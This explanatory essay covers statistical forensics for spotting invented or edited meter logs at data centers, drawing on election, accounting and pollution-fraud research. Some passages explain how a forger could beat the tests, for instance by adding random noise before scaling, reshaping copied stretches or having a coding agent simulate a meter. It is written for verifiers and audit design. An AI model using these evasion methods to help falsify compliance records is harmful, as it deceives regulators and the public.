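Anyone who invents a log has to choose every digit, including final digits that don't matter to the deception. People choose such digits unevenly, and a verifier can check for this using only the reported numbers. Investigators have tried this on election returns, company accounts, government statistics and pollution reports, with mixed results. Meter readings pose a further problem because genuine readings can have stranger digit patterns than forged ones.

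### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are far more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

This comes to 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2, and only 4.6 percent for 9.

*Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud* (Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook, 2011) shows why with the example of a $100 investment that doubles every year. Its value begins with 1 for the 12 months it takes to reach $200, with 2 for about the next seven, and with 9 for less than two. The value takes almost 40 months to grow tenfold, so its first digit is 1 for 30 percent of the time, and the cycle starts again at $1,000. More generally, numbers follow the law if they spread evenly over several powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 to 2 is 30.1 percent of the distance from 1 to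 10. Figures pooled from many unrelated sources often come close to such a spread.

The law also predicts later digits. For the second digit,

P(d) = sum of log10(1 + 1/(10k + d)) for k = 1 to 9

Under Benford's law, the expected shares of second digits fall only from 12.0 percent for 0 to 8.5 percent for 9. By the fourth digit, the shares are almost equal, between 9.98 and 10.02 percent.

### Why first digits mislead on telemetry

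Power readings from a site that runs between 96 and 104 megawatts can begin only with 9 or 1. If the load spreads evenly over that range, about 1,440 of the 2,880 quarter-hourly readings in a 30-day month begin with 9, while Benford's law predicts 132. A first-digit test would therefore flag this site every month, even if the operator reported honestly. A second-digit test would also flag it, because readings from 96 to 104 never have a second digit between 1 and 5.

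Most telemetry has the same problem because engineers design equipment to stay within narrow limits. Voltages on a 480-volt circuit nearly always begin with 4, and the frequency of a 60-hertz grid rarely leaves the range from 59 to 61 hertz. Elections have a milder version of the problem. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* points out that legal limits on the size of polling stations change the first digits of honest vote counts.

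Benford's law might suit some columns of the job scheduler's log, because jobs can last from seconds to weeks and use anywhere from a few watt-hours to many megawatt-hours. But schedulers often stop jobs at fixed time limits, and engineers tend to request chips in multiples of eight, so a verifier would first have to check whether genuine logs follow the law.

### When last digits should be uniform

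Last digits are more promising because they should be almost uniform for a much wider range of data. In *What the Numbers Say*, Beber and Scacco (2012) prove this for numbers whose distribution is close to a straight line over any ten consecutive values and falls to zero at both ends. Numbers ending in 9 are slightly more common than those ending in 0 where the distribution slopes upward and slightly less common where it slopes downward, and the two effects cancel.

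Their simulations show where this fails. As a rule of thumb, the standard deviation should be at least 10 units of the last digit, and the data shouldn't contain many one- or two-digit numbers or pile up at a fixed maximum. For a power log, the unit is the smallest step recorded. If a site's load has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, that is 20 steps for readings to the nearest tenth of a megawatt, which meets the rule, but only two steps for readings to the nearest megawatt. At the site that runs between 96 and 104, whole-megawatt readings cannot end in 5.

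### A month of quarter-hourly readings

Suppose the log has enough resolution, so each digit should end about 288 of the month's 2,880 readings. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from this:

chi-square = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Chance alone gives genuine readings an average of 9, and they exceed 16.9 only 5 percent of the time. Now suppose an employee types in invented readings and avoids 0 and 5 because they look too round. The employee uses each of them 8 percent of the time and the other eight digits equally:

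| Last digit | Expected count | Typical count | Added to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 288 each | 230 each | 11.5 each |
| The other eight | 288 each | 302 each | 0.7 each |

The habit adds about 29 in total to the average statistic, raising it to 38. A verifier using the 5 percent threshold would flag about 98 percent of such months.

A single day shows almost nothing. With 96 readings, the habit adds only 1 to the statistic, and the verifier would flag about 8 percent of forged days, compared with 5 percent of honest ones. The amount added grows in proportion to the number of readings:

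amount added = number of readings × sum of (digit's share − 0.1)² ÷ 0.1

In this example, each reading adds 0.01, and the verifier needs about 16 days of data for an 80 percent chance of catching the forger. If the forger used 0 and 5 each 9 percent of the time, the verifier would need four times as much data.

### Honest meters with uneven digits

Ordinary metering and data processing can push the statistic much higher than this forger does:

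- A large site's energy meter may send a pulse for each fixed amount of energy. If a pulse stands for 40 kilowatt-hours, every reading in kilowatt-hours ends in 0.
- To turn a quarter-hour's energy into average power, software multiplies it by four. If the energy is in whole kilowatt-hours, every power reading is an even number of kilowatts. Over a month this adds 2,880 to the statistic, a hundred times as much as the forger did.
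- If software converts whole degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius and rounds to one decimal place, the result can never end in 5. This adds 320.
- Spreadsheets often drop zeros at the end of a decimal, so 97.40 becomes 97.4. A verifier who reads the last printed character will count a 4 and never find a 0.

Repeated values can make honest data look fabricated. The 16.9 threshold is valid only if the last digits are independent. If a sensor updates once an hour but the log has four entries an hour, each digit is counted four times, and the statistic for honest data averages 36 instead of 9. A load that barely changes between readings has a similar effect.

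To avoid these false alarms, the verifier should ask for the meter's original units and check its step size. Better still, inspectors could record the meter's output while they control it, then compare later logs with that record instead of assuming uniform digits.

### How people invent digits

Beber and Scacco review several experiments in which people tried to write random digits. Most people favored some digits, often 1, 2 and 3. They also wrote too many pairs of neighboring digits, such as 12 and 23, and too few pairs of distant digits. In one experiment with 46 students, scientists and administrative staff, neither scientific training nor a course in statistics made people better at it. In other experiments, people who were offered money for convincing randomness showed the same biases.

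The strongest habit was avoiding repetition. Of 458 students who each wrote 25 digits, 70 percent never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen only 8 percent of the time with random digits. This habit could expose a forger faster than the chi-square test does. In one day of genuine readings, the last digit should match that of the previous reading nine or ten times. A forger with the students' habit would produce one or two matches, and genuine readings would have so few on only about three days in a thousand. The verifier would still have to check that the real load was not rising or falling steadily, because that can also prevent repeats.

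Invented research data are a close parallel to invented meter readings. Beber and Scacco describe three research fraud cases that the US Office of Research Integrity published in 2002. In one, a scientist wrote down radiation counter readings for measurements that never took place. In each case, the last digits were unevenly distributed in the suspect data but uniform in comparable data from the same case. All three researchers admitted wrongdoing, although one withdrew the admission before accepting the finding. The office's best-known case also relied partly on digits, but the office's findings were overturned on appeal.

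### Last digits in election returns

Democratic Audit's *Detecting election fraud* (2019) considers the last-digit method promising because it requires only the return sheets. Beber and Scacco tested it on elections with different reputations:

| Election | Data | Last digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2002 | 5,976 wards | Uniform |
| Senegal, 2000, widely considered clean | Polling stations | Uniform (p = 0.45 and 0.80) |
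| Senegal, 2007, disputed | Polling stations | Uneven (p = 0.001 and 0.002) |
| Nigeria, 2003, widespread fraud | 204 wards in Plateau state | Uneven (p = 0.01 or less in all four columns) |

Here p is the probability that uniform digits would produce counts at least this uneven. In Nigeria, almost three times as many wards failed the test as we would expect by chance.

The details match the laboratory findings less well. The Nigerian sheets had too many zeros, which people in experiments usually avoid. Without the zeros, the unevenness was no longer significant (p = 0.11). The sheets also didn't show the expected shortage of repeated digits. Tired officials who rounded their counts could have produced the extra zeros without intending fraud. Beber and Scacco reply that rounded totals would often disagree with the sum of the parties' votes, and that the wards with many addition errors were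 generally not the ones with suspicious digits. They suggest that officials chose a round total and worked backward to the parties' votes, which is plausible, but a digit test can't confirm it.

*A novel Benford-based approach for detecting statistical anomalies in precinct-level election data* (2026) extends the idea to the last two digits together. This could expose subtler habits but needs more data. Quarter-hourly readings over a 30-day month provide, on average, fewer than 29 examples of each of the 100 possible pairs.

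### The dispute over second digits

In *Election Forensics*, Mebane (2006) applied a second-digit test to American presidential elections. If vote counts follow Benford's law, their second digits should average 4.187. Deckert and colleagues argued that departures from this value are a poor indicator of fraud.

They first simulated 136 elections, each with 1,000 districts. To simulate fraud, they moved an average of 15 percent of the loser's votes to the winner. When districts varied in size, the test flagged 34 percent of honest vote counts and missed 60 percent of fraudulent ones. When all districts were the same size, it flagged 80 of 102 honest counts and 72 of 102 fraudulent ones.

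They then looked at real elections where they had other evidence of fraud. Ukraine's supreme court annulled the presidential runoff of November 2004, and voters repeated it in December under much closer observation. The second digits of turnout averaged 4.22 in the fraudulent runoff and 4.39 in the repeat, so the fraudulent vote fit the law better. But with only 755 counties, chance alone moves the average by about 0.1, which weakens the comparison.

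A stronger example comes from the Donetsk region in 2007, where officials moved at least 100,000 votes from the Party of Regions to the Socialists. The fake votes made up as much as 80 percent of the Socialists' total, yet the second digits of the party's counts averaged 4.08, close to the average that Benford's law predicts. The Party of Regions lost only 5 to 10 percent of its votes, but its second digits averaged 3.66, farther from the prediction. Precinct sizes heavily influenced that average, much as a site's capacity determines the leading digits of its power readings.

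In reply, Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, agrees that a second-digit average other than 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. Votes in Los Angeles deviated strongly from it in 2000 and 2004, and no reasonable person suspects massive fraud there. But Mebane considers the simulations irrelevant because they used numbers from bell curves, whose second digits generally don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. Some of the simulated precincts also had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than real ones. Mebane thinks the test might work if researchers could predict the digits of an honest election from the way people vote, but leaves open whether they can.

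Both sides therefore think the test needs a theory of what digits look like in genuine data. A data-center verifier can find this out more easily than an election researcher, because inspectors can watch a meter for a month, but researchers cannot rerun an election under observation.

### Round percentages and round ratios

Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov looked at ratios instead of counts in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (2014). They suspected that Russian officials were aiming for attractive percentages, such as a turnout of 85 percent. In seven national elections, each with more than 90,000 polling stations, they counted the stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Roughly 19 percent of stations should fall in this group by chance. To get a more exact figure, they simulated each election 10,000 times,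 with every voter acting independently.

The Russian elections of 2000 and 2003 matched the simulations. From 2004 on, every election had at least about 1,000 more polling stations with whole percentages than expected, and the excess reached almost 2,000 in 2008. None of the 10,000 simulations produced an excess that large. Russian results showed no excess of half percentages such as 84.5, and elections in Germany, Poland and Spain showed no excess of whole percentages.

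This evidence is harder to explain without fraud than the extra zeros in Nigeria. Russian officials recorded only counts, not percentages, so rounding while counting would not have produced whole percentages. Most of the excess came from 15 regions, which also showed other signs of fraud. The method can't measure how many votes were false, though, since a dishonest station may report a percentage that isn't round.

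A verifier could look for the same habit in PUE. Suppose the log gives power to a hundredth of a megawatt, and honest PUE varies between 1.15 and 1.25. About 10 percent of readings should fall within 0.0005 of a whole hundredth, such as 1.20, which is 288 readings in a month with a standard deviation of 16. If a forger chose a round PUE for one reading in twenty and calculated the cooling power from it, the count would rise to about 418.

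Round numbers in a single column are weaker evidence of fabrication. Control systems use round targets, so a coolant reading that stays at exactly 25.0 °C for hours may only mean that the valves work well.

### Accounts, deficits and emissions

Accounting data suit Benford's law better than power readings do, because payments range from a few dollars to millions. Beber and Scacco cite Mark Nigrini, who in 1999 described the law's use against tax and accounting fraud, and mention an experiment in which digit tests reduced the net benefit of evading tax. Crossing Wall Street's *Benford's Law and Greece* quotes the economist Tim Harford's example of a manager who needs receipts only for expenses over £20 and files many claims for £18 and £19, which adds too many leading 1s. Harford also notes that the monthly returns Bernard Madoff reported in his investment fraud were consistent with Benford's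 law.

In the best-known use of digit tests on public statistics, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, tested the figures on deficits and related measures that governments reported to the EU's statistics office. The sample covered a decade of data from 27 countries, according to Elliott (2015), in *Could Data Science Have Saved Greece*. Among the euro countries, Greece's figures deviated most from Benford's law.

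Greece had misreported its deficit. Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, recalls that a new prime minister announced in late 2009 that it was about 12.5 percent of national output, not 3.7 percent. But the digit study came out two years later, so it did not predict the scandal. Some country has to come first in any ranking, and one correct case does not show how often the test would wrongly flag an honest government.

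*Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up, addressed part of this problem by comparing deficit data with social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. The deficit data deviated more from Benford's law in 26 of the 27 countries. Rauch and colleagues conclude that governments widely misreport their deficits and that the test works. But even honest deficit figures may fit the law less well than social security figures do. A result that applies to almost every country can't distinguish between these explanations.

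Pollution reports are closer to data-center telemetry, because companies measure or estimate their own emissions and send the figures to a regulator. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that American plants reported with readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's own monitors. Large reported reductions did not always appear in the monitors' readings. De Marchi and Hamilton also used those readings to decide which digit pattern to expect. If the first digits of the measured concentrations became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the same of the companies' figures. A verifier could use a sealed meter in this way, although comparing the amounts directly would usually be more informative than comparing their digits.

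Digit tests may also help track changes in reporting. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied Benford's law to lead emissions data around a change in regulation and found signs that accuracy had improved. A verifier could similarly compare the digits in a data center's reports before and after an agreement takes effect, but would have to rule out new meters or software, which could change the digits on the same date.

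### Numbers written by language models

A forger today might ask a language model to produce the log, but models are poor at choosing random numbers unaided. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that the numbers they choose are often predictable and depend on the model and the language of the request.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models from Google and Alibaba for a random digit from 0 to 9 in 1,024 separate requests. All four models for which they report this test failed a chi-square test overwhelmingly. The models tended to favor certain numbers, such as 7 and 42, and changing the randomness settings didn't solve the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see all its earlier choices, its digits became reasonably uniform, but it avoided values close to the previous one. People also avoid repeats, but they favor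 neighboring digits, so a verifier that looks only for human patterns could miss digits invented by a model.

Training data may be one cause. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) showed that digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all digits equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of Mistral-7B's output.

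A forger would probably request a whole table at once, which works better than requesting each number separately. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 numbers from each of 15 statistical distributions. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, the median model passed the statistical test for 7 percent of the distributions and the best model for 40 percent. With one number per request, ten of the 11 models passed for none. In longer tests of two models, quality declined once a list exceeded about 1,000 numbers, or about ten days of quarter-hourly readings.

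None of these experiments involved faking a meter log, so the size of the effect in a real forgery is unknown. A strong bias would show up quickly. If 20 percent of the last digits were 7s and the other digits were equally common, a single day of data would add about 11 to the chi-square statistic, and the verifier would have a 60 percent chance of catching it.

But a model can avoid the problem by writing a short program that calls a random number generator. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the usual practice when people need statistically reliable numbers. Gu and colleagues found that advanced models, given the code for a simple generator and a starting number, could work through the steps without running the code. A digit test would therefore catch a forger who pasted a chatbot's table into the log, but not one who asked a coding agent to simulate the meter.

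### Edited and computer-generated readings

The last-digit test can also catch some edits to genuine records, such as multiplying every column by 0.8. Suppose the meter records to tenths of a megawatt. The readings 100.0, 100.1, 100.2, 100.3 and 100.4 become 80.00, 80.08, 80.16, 80.24 and 80.32. Rounding to tenths gives 80.0, 80.1, 80.2, 80.2 and 80.3, so two different readings have become 80.2. This also happens at 80.6, 81.0 and every fourth value after that. As a result, each even last digit appears in 12 percent of the readings and each odd one in 8 percent.

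| Change to a month of genuine readings | Last digits afterward | Added to chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.8 and round to tenths | Even 12% each, odd 8% each | 115 |
| Cut the highest 5% to exactly 103.0 MW | 0 rises to 14.5% | 65 |
| Subtract exactly 20 MW | Uniform | 0 |
| Submit last year's readings | Uniform | 0 |
| Replace with computer-generated readings | Uniform | 0 |

Four days of readings would give the verifier about an 80 percent chance of detecting the multiplication. The operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a calibration factor that its software applies after the meter rounds the reading, so the verifier should ask for the factor and the original values. The verifier should also count the columns it tests, because at a 5 percent threshold, about one honest column in twenty will fail.

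A forger who knows about the test can easily defeat it by adding a random fraction of one meter step to each reading before multiplying, which removes the pattern. Kobak and colleagues recommend almost the same technique to analysts for removing false peaks that come from dividing whole numbers.

Beber and Scacco acknowledge that their method detects only numbers that people invent without an algorithm. They argue that it is still worthwhile because having to evade it makes cheating harder for officials. That may be true at a polling station where someone fills in the sheets by hand overnight, but a data-center operator has staff who write software and can evade the test with a few lines of code.

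## Time-series tests for invented or edited records

Digit tests do not depend on the order of the readings, so a forger with a random number generator can pass them. A convincing order is harder to invent because a data center's load at noon depends on what was running at 11:45, thermometers in the same aisle measure the same air, and instruments drift, fail and get replaced. Each of these leaves traces in a genuine log that a verifier can test for.

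### Autocorrelation and spectrum

Autocorrelation measures how closely the readings in a series resemble earlier ones. At a lag of k readings,

autocorrelation = Σ(reading at t − mean)(reading at t + k − mean) ÷ Σ(reading at t − mean)²

The verifier should first subtract the usual value for each hour of the week, because otherwise the daily cycle dominates the result. Suppose the residuals at a 100-megawatt site have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts and an autocorrelation of 0.8 between successive quarter-hourly readings. These values are only an example, and a verifier would have to measure them at each site.

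A forger might draw a plausible daily curve and add separate random noise to each point. The standard deviation can be exactly right, but the autocorrelation will be near zero, give or take 1 ÷ √n, or about 0.1 for a day of 96 readings. The forged load also jumps around too much:

typical change between readings = standard deviation × √[2 × (1 − autocorrelation)]

This comes to 1.3 megawatts for the genuine log and 2.8 megawatts for the forged one, so one day of data would be enough to detect the forgery.

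A better forger makes each departure from the daily curve equal to 0.8 times the previous one plus some new noise. That reproduces the correlation between neighboring departures, but the correlation between departures six hours (24 steps) apart is only 0.8^24, or about 0.005. If the site runs jobs that last for days, a genuine log would stay correlated for much longer.

The spectrum presents the same information by frequency. It divides the variation in the log among slow and fast cycles:

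power at frequency f = |Σ reading at t × e^(−2πift)|² ÷ n

In quarter-hourly data, the shortest detectable cycle is 30 minutes. Cycles of 30 to 60 minutes account for half of the variation if the noise is independent, but only 7 percent if it has an autocorrelation of 0.8 that fades as just described. In a log with one reading a minute, the spectrum may also contain peaks from equipment, such as a chiller compressor that switches on every 20 minutes.

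Ordinary software can distort both statistics. An hourly moving average raises the autocorrelation and removes cycles of exactly 60, 30 and 20 minutes, including the compressor's. Many industrial databases save space by storing a new value only when a reading changes by more than a set amount, which produces flat stretches and sudden steps. Batteries and power limits can also make a genuine load smoother. The verifier therefore needs to know how the operator's software processes readings before deciding what a genuine log should look like.

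### Noise that changes with the load

If an instrument takes readings so often that the real quantity barely moves between them, most of the change from one reading to the next is noise:

noise = √(average squared change between successive readings ÷ 2)

With 1,000 readings, this estimate is accurate to about 3 percent. The verifier can calculate it separately for periods of low, medium and high load. Some instruments have about the same noise at every level, while in others it grows in proportion to the reading. An edit that reduces a reading from 100 to 80 megawatts therefore affects the noise differently depending on the instrument:

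| Edit | If genuine noise is constant | If genuine noise is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 20 MW | No trace | Noise 25% too high |
| Multiply by 0.8 | Noise 20% too low | No trace |

Real instruments often have both constant and proportional noise, so either edit may leave a smaller trace. An invented log with the same amount of noise at every load would fail the test if the instrument's noise is proportional.

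The noise can change for many innocent reasons. If new firmware averages four times as many measurements into each reading, the noise halves. A different mix of jobs can also change the fast fluctuations in the load, which this formula can't separate from the instrument's own noise. The test is more reliable on a steady quantity, such as the temperature of a large water tank.

### Sensor-noise fingerprints

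Small differences in manufacturing can give two sensors of the same model slightly different noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) tried to use these differences in noise to identify 44 sensors. Twenty-one came from working water-treatment and water-distribution test beds, including flow meters and pressure sensors of the kind a cooling plant might use. The other 23 were cheap ultrasonic distance sensors.

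The researchers recorded each sensor once a second and settled on dividing the data into two-minute pieces. They calculated eight features of each piece, including the standard deviation, the skewness and the center of the spectrum, and used a classifier to identify which sensor of that model had produced it. Accuracy ranged from 90 percent for three ultrasonic level sensors to 99 percent for two radar sensors. Guessing is more likely to succeed in such small groups, and would be right half the time with two sensors. But accuracy stayed at 96 to 98 percent as the researchers increased one group of cheap sensors from 5 to 20.

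The level sensors had to be measuring still water, because waves would have hidden their noise. *Noise matters* (Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur, 2018) uses a model of the plant to predict the reading, and its fingerprint combines noise from the sensor and from the process it measures. This method identified sensors in the water-treatment test bed with up to 98 percent accuracy.

It is unclear how long a fingerprint lasts. Ahmed and colleagues tested the level sensors at various times over six months and found their fingerprints stable. They still recommend retraining the classifier after every maintenance cycle, and they say wear may change a fingerprint, especially in conditions harsher than a test bed's. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator would need inspectors present each time, because the operator could otherwise replace a sensor with a false one, describe the work as maintenance and supply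 the new fingerprint itself.

Noise fingerprints also don't protect against copied data, since a recording of a sensor includes its noise. The researchers propose disturbing the measurement at a random time and checking that the log changes as expected. A forger would need about a minute of readings to notice the disturbance, and by then the false log would already be missing the expected change.

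A verifier could use noise fingerprints to detect readings copied from another hall, but only with the original high-frequency readings. Averaging 900 one-second readings into a 15-minute average reduces independent noise by a factor of 30, and rounding may remove the rest.

### Disturbances that sensors share

When an air handler changes speed, all the thermometers in an aisle should respond. To test for this, the verifier removes the effect of the computing load from each series and averages the remaining fluctuations across sensors. If the average correlation between sensors is ρ,

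variance of the average = variance of one sensor × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ number of sensors]

Suppose 20 thermometers each fluctuate by 0.3 K, and half of the variance is shared, so ρ is 0.5. Their average should fluctuate by about 0.22 K. If a forger invents separate noise for each thermometer, the average will fluctuate by only about 0.07 K. If the forger instead copies one column and adds a constant to each copy, the fluctuations will match perfectly and the average will fluctuate too much, by the full 0.3 K.

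Readings from real thermometers may not change together if a partition separates their air or if their clocks differ by longer than the disturbance lasts. The verifier should therefore use readings that inspectors have watched, rather than a floor plan, to learn which sensors' readings normally change together.

### Gaps and clock drift

Genuine logs usually have gaps, and the pattern of the gaps depends on their cause. If two sensors each lose 1 percent of their readings independently, both should be missing at the same time for only about four minutes in a month. If both send their readings through one network switch and the switch causes the losses, their gaps will coincide for most of the 432 minutes that each loses. A forger who deletes readings at random from each column to make the log look realistic will not reproduce these shared gaps. However, many loggers store readings during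 a network failure and send them later, so a log with no gaps can be genuine.

An operator may also hide activity by leaving gaps in the records. Suppose the utility's meter shows that a site drew more than 95 megawatts for 10 percent of the year, and the operator's rack meters had 50 outages. If outages were unrelated to load, about five would fall in those busy periods, with a standard deviation of about two. If 20 did, the operator would need to explain why. One innocent explanation is overheating, since equipment may fail more often under heavy load.

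Clock drift leaves another trace in the log. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month. The verifier can measure the drift by matching each day of the log to an independent record of mains frequency and plotting the time difference. The points should lie close to a straight line until someone resets the clock. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) cites earlier work that used such differences to identify individual computers remotely. Industrial sensors are usually too simple for this, according to Ahmed and colleagues, so the test suits the computers that record the readings. It is useless where the operator synchronizes all its clocks over a network, as a modern data center probably would.

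### Steps at maintenance dates

Replacing or recalibrating a meter often shifts its readings slightly. The verifier can compare the averages before and after the date in the maintenance log:

step in standard errors = (mean after − mean before) ÷ [standard deviation × √(1 ÷ n before + 1 ÷ n after)]

Here n must be the number of independent readings, which is smaller than the number of readings in the log. If the autocorrelation fades in the simple way described above,

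independent readings ≈ readings × (1 − autocorrelation) ÷ (1 + autocorrelation)

With an autocorrelation of 0.8, a month of 2,880 readings gives only as much information about the mean as 320 independent readings. If a recalibration raises the readings by 0.5 megawatts, the step is 3.2 standard errors with a month of data on each side. A verifier who treated all the readings as independent would calculate 9.5 and be far too confident. The load may also change that month, so it is better to test the ratio of the meter's readings to those of another meter on the same circuit.

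A step in the readings with no matching maintenance entry might mean that someone began editing the log that day, or that a technician forgot to record the work. A maintenance entry with no step is weak evidence of fabrication, because a well-calibrated replacement sensor should give almost the same readings as the old one. It would be more suspicious if the new sensor also had exactly the same noise and drift.

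Sensor faults can imitate most of these signs of forgery. Abshari and Sridhar (2025) note in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, a review of anomaly detection methods, that operators often can't distinguish attacks from faults during an incident. A verifier examining last month's log has more time and can ask for the broken part.

### Copied stretches

An operator that needs a quiet week in its log might copy one from elsewhere in the same log. To find exact copies, the verifier searches for any block of, say, eight consecutive readings that appears more than once. A computer can do this for years of data in seconds.

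Exact repeats are very unlikely in noisy data with fine resolution. If two readings vary independently around the same average, the probability that they match is about

probability of a match ≈ 0.28 ÷ standard deviation in recording steps

At the example site, a standard deviation of 2 megawatts is 20 steps of a tenth of a megawatt, so the probability that the first pair of readings matches is 1.4 percent. Once one pair matches, the next pair is more likely to match, because each reading depends on the one before. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the unpredictable part of each reading has a standard deviation of 12 steps, which raises the probability for each later pair to 2.4 percent. The probability that all eight pairs match is therefore about 0.014 × 0.0235^7, or 6 in 100 trillion.

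A year of quarter-hourly readings has about 600 million pairs of starting points, so chance should produce about 0.00003 matches. If the log records power only in whole megawatts, the same calculation gives about 3,400 chance matches a year. The verifier would then need much longer blocks or the original readings.

Duplicated data can also have innocent causes. A stuck sensor repeats a single value, some software fills gaps with readings from the previous day, and a logger may send the same file twice after a network failure. An hour can also appear twice when clocks go back in autumn. The verifier should ignore constant stretches and ask the operator about the other duplicates.

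A forger can defeat an exact search by slightly changing the copied readings. If the forger multiplies the block by 0.8, the verifier can still find it by calculating the correlation between blocks, which scaling barely affects. Adding fresh noise as large as the original fluctuations reduces the correlation to 0.71 but makes the fluctuations 41 percent too large. A careful forger could shrink the copied fluctuations before adding noise, so that the combined fluctuations are the right size and the correlation is 0.8. A copied day might then escape notice among thousands of comparisons, but a copied week would probably still stand out. The verifier should keep every log it receives from every site, because the original may be in another building's records.

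### Readings just below a limit

If an agreement caps a site at 100 megawatts, an operator that sometimes exceeds the cap might change 100.4 to 99.7. Small edits like this would be hard to find one at a time, but together they leave too many readings just below the limit and too few just above it. McCrary's density test, published in 2008, looks for this sudden drop. The verifier sorts the readings into narrow bins, fits a curve to the bin heights on each side of the limit, and extends both curves to the limit:

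jump = ln(density just above the limit) − ln(density just below it)

standard error ≈ √[4.8 ÷ (n × h) × (1 ÷ density above + 1 ÷ density below)]

Here h is the width of the range used on each side. Suppose 5 percent of unaltered hourly readings would fall in each megawatt near the limit, and the operator moves half of the readings between 100 and 101 megawatts to just below 100. The density becomes 2.5 percent per megawatt above the limit and 7.5 percent below it, and the jump is −1.1. With h at one megawatt, a year of readings gives a standard error of 0.17, so the jump is more than six standard errors from zero. A month gives a standard error of 0.6, which is barely small enough to detect the jump. Both standard errors would be larger in practice because successive readings are not independent.

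*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) applied this test to Chinese air pollution data. Local officials' evaluations depended partly on the number of "blue-sky days", when the city's pollution index was 100 or lower. From 2006 to 2010, a city earned full marks for air quality if more than 85 percent of its days qualified. An earlier paper, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, had already found a sudden drop at 100 in the distribution of published index values for 37 cities.

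Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential daily measurements used to calculate the index for 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They needed the measurements because the index formula can create a jump at 100 even when no one has edited the data. For sulfur dioxide, unedited index values would be three times as dense just above 100 as just below it. A verifier should likewise test raw meter readings instead of figures calculated from them by software.

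For PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across), 61 of 111 cities had a significant drop at the limit. At a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would flag five or six. The researchers found no such evidence for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted as blue-sky, so officials had little reason to change those readings. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false.

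Cities also closed factories to reach their targets. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this could produce many days below the limit but not a sudden drop in the number of days just above it, because no city can control its air quality so precisely. That argument doesn't apply to data centers, because software can hold a site's power just below a 100-megawatt cap. An accurate log would then also show a sharp drop in the number of readings at the cap. The verifier would have to check whether the utility's meter also stayed below the cap and whether the chips slowed down at those times.

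The test also misses an operator that subtracts the same amount from every reading. Ghanem and Zhang considered this unlikely in cities that had to report every day, but a data center could easily do it.

### Official air readings and the US embassy's monitors

An independent instrument can resolve some of these doubts. *Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2015) compared the city's daily index with readings from a monitor at the US embassy. Until the end of 2012, the official data had suspiciously few values just above 100, but the embassy's data had no such gap. Temporary driving bans or factory closures are a poor explanation for the difference because they would have cleaned the embassy's air too.

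Stoerk also compared both series with Benford's law over moving 60-day periods. The official data fit it poorly until the end of 2012 and closely afterward, while the fit of the embassy's data did not change. But the city changed its index formula on the same date, increasing the number of pollutants from three to six, and this alone could have changed the digits. The official series ended in March 2013, so the evidence of improvement covers only 78 days. Stoerk acknowledges that a shift in the entire distribution would have gone undetected.

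Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, found signs that misreporting had continued in another form. They compared hourly readings of fine particles from US diplomatic monitors in five cities with an average of nearby government stations, from January 2015 to June 2017. They then looked for single hours when the usual relationship broke down, using a threshold that chance would cross 1 percent of the time:

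| City | Divergent hours expected | Divergent hours found | Share with government readings too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 63.5% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 78.8% |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 48.7% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 67.8% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73.2% |

Low government readings were more common when the American monitors recorded heavy pollution, as one would expect if officials were hiding the worst hours. However, part of this link would appear even without tampering, because local smoke that raises only the American reading makes the hour look more polluted and the government reading look too low.

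Turiel and Kaufmann first checked their method on five pairs of neighboring stations in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect tampering. These pairs had about as many divergent hours as would be expected by chance, which supports the count of divergences but not the link to heavy pollution. They then checked it on two Chinese cities where officials had tampered with a monitor in September and October 2017 by stuffing cotton yarn into it or spraying it with mist. The method flagged those months in both cities. It also flagged seven of the 20 earlier two-month periods and none of the 14 later ones. Turiel and Kaufmann infer that the tampering began earlier and stopped after the officials were caught. This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed the earlier cases.

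### Power-plant monitors and satellites

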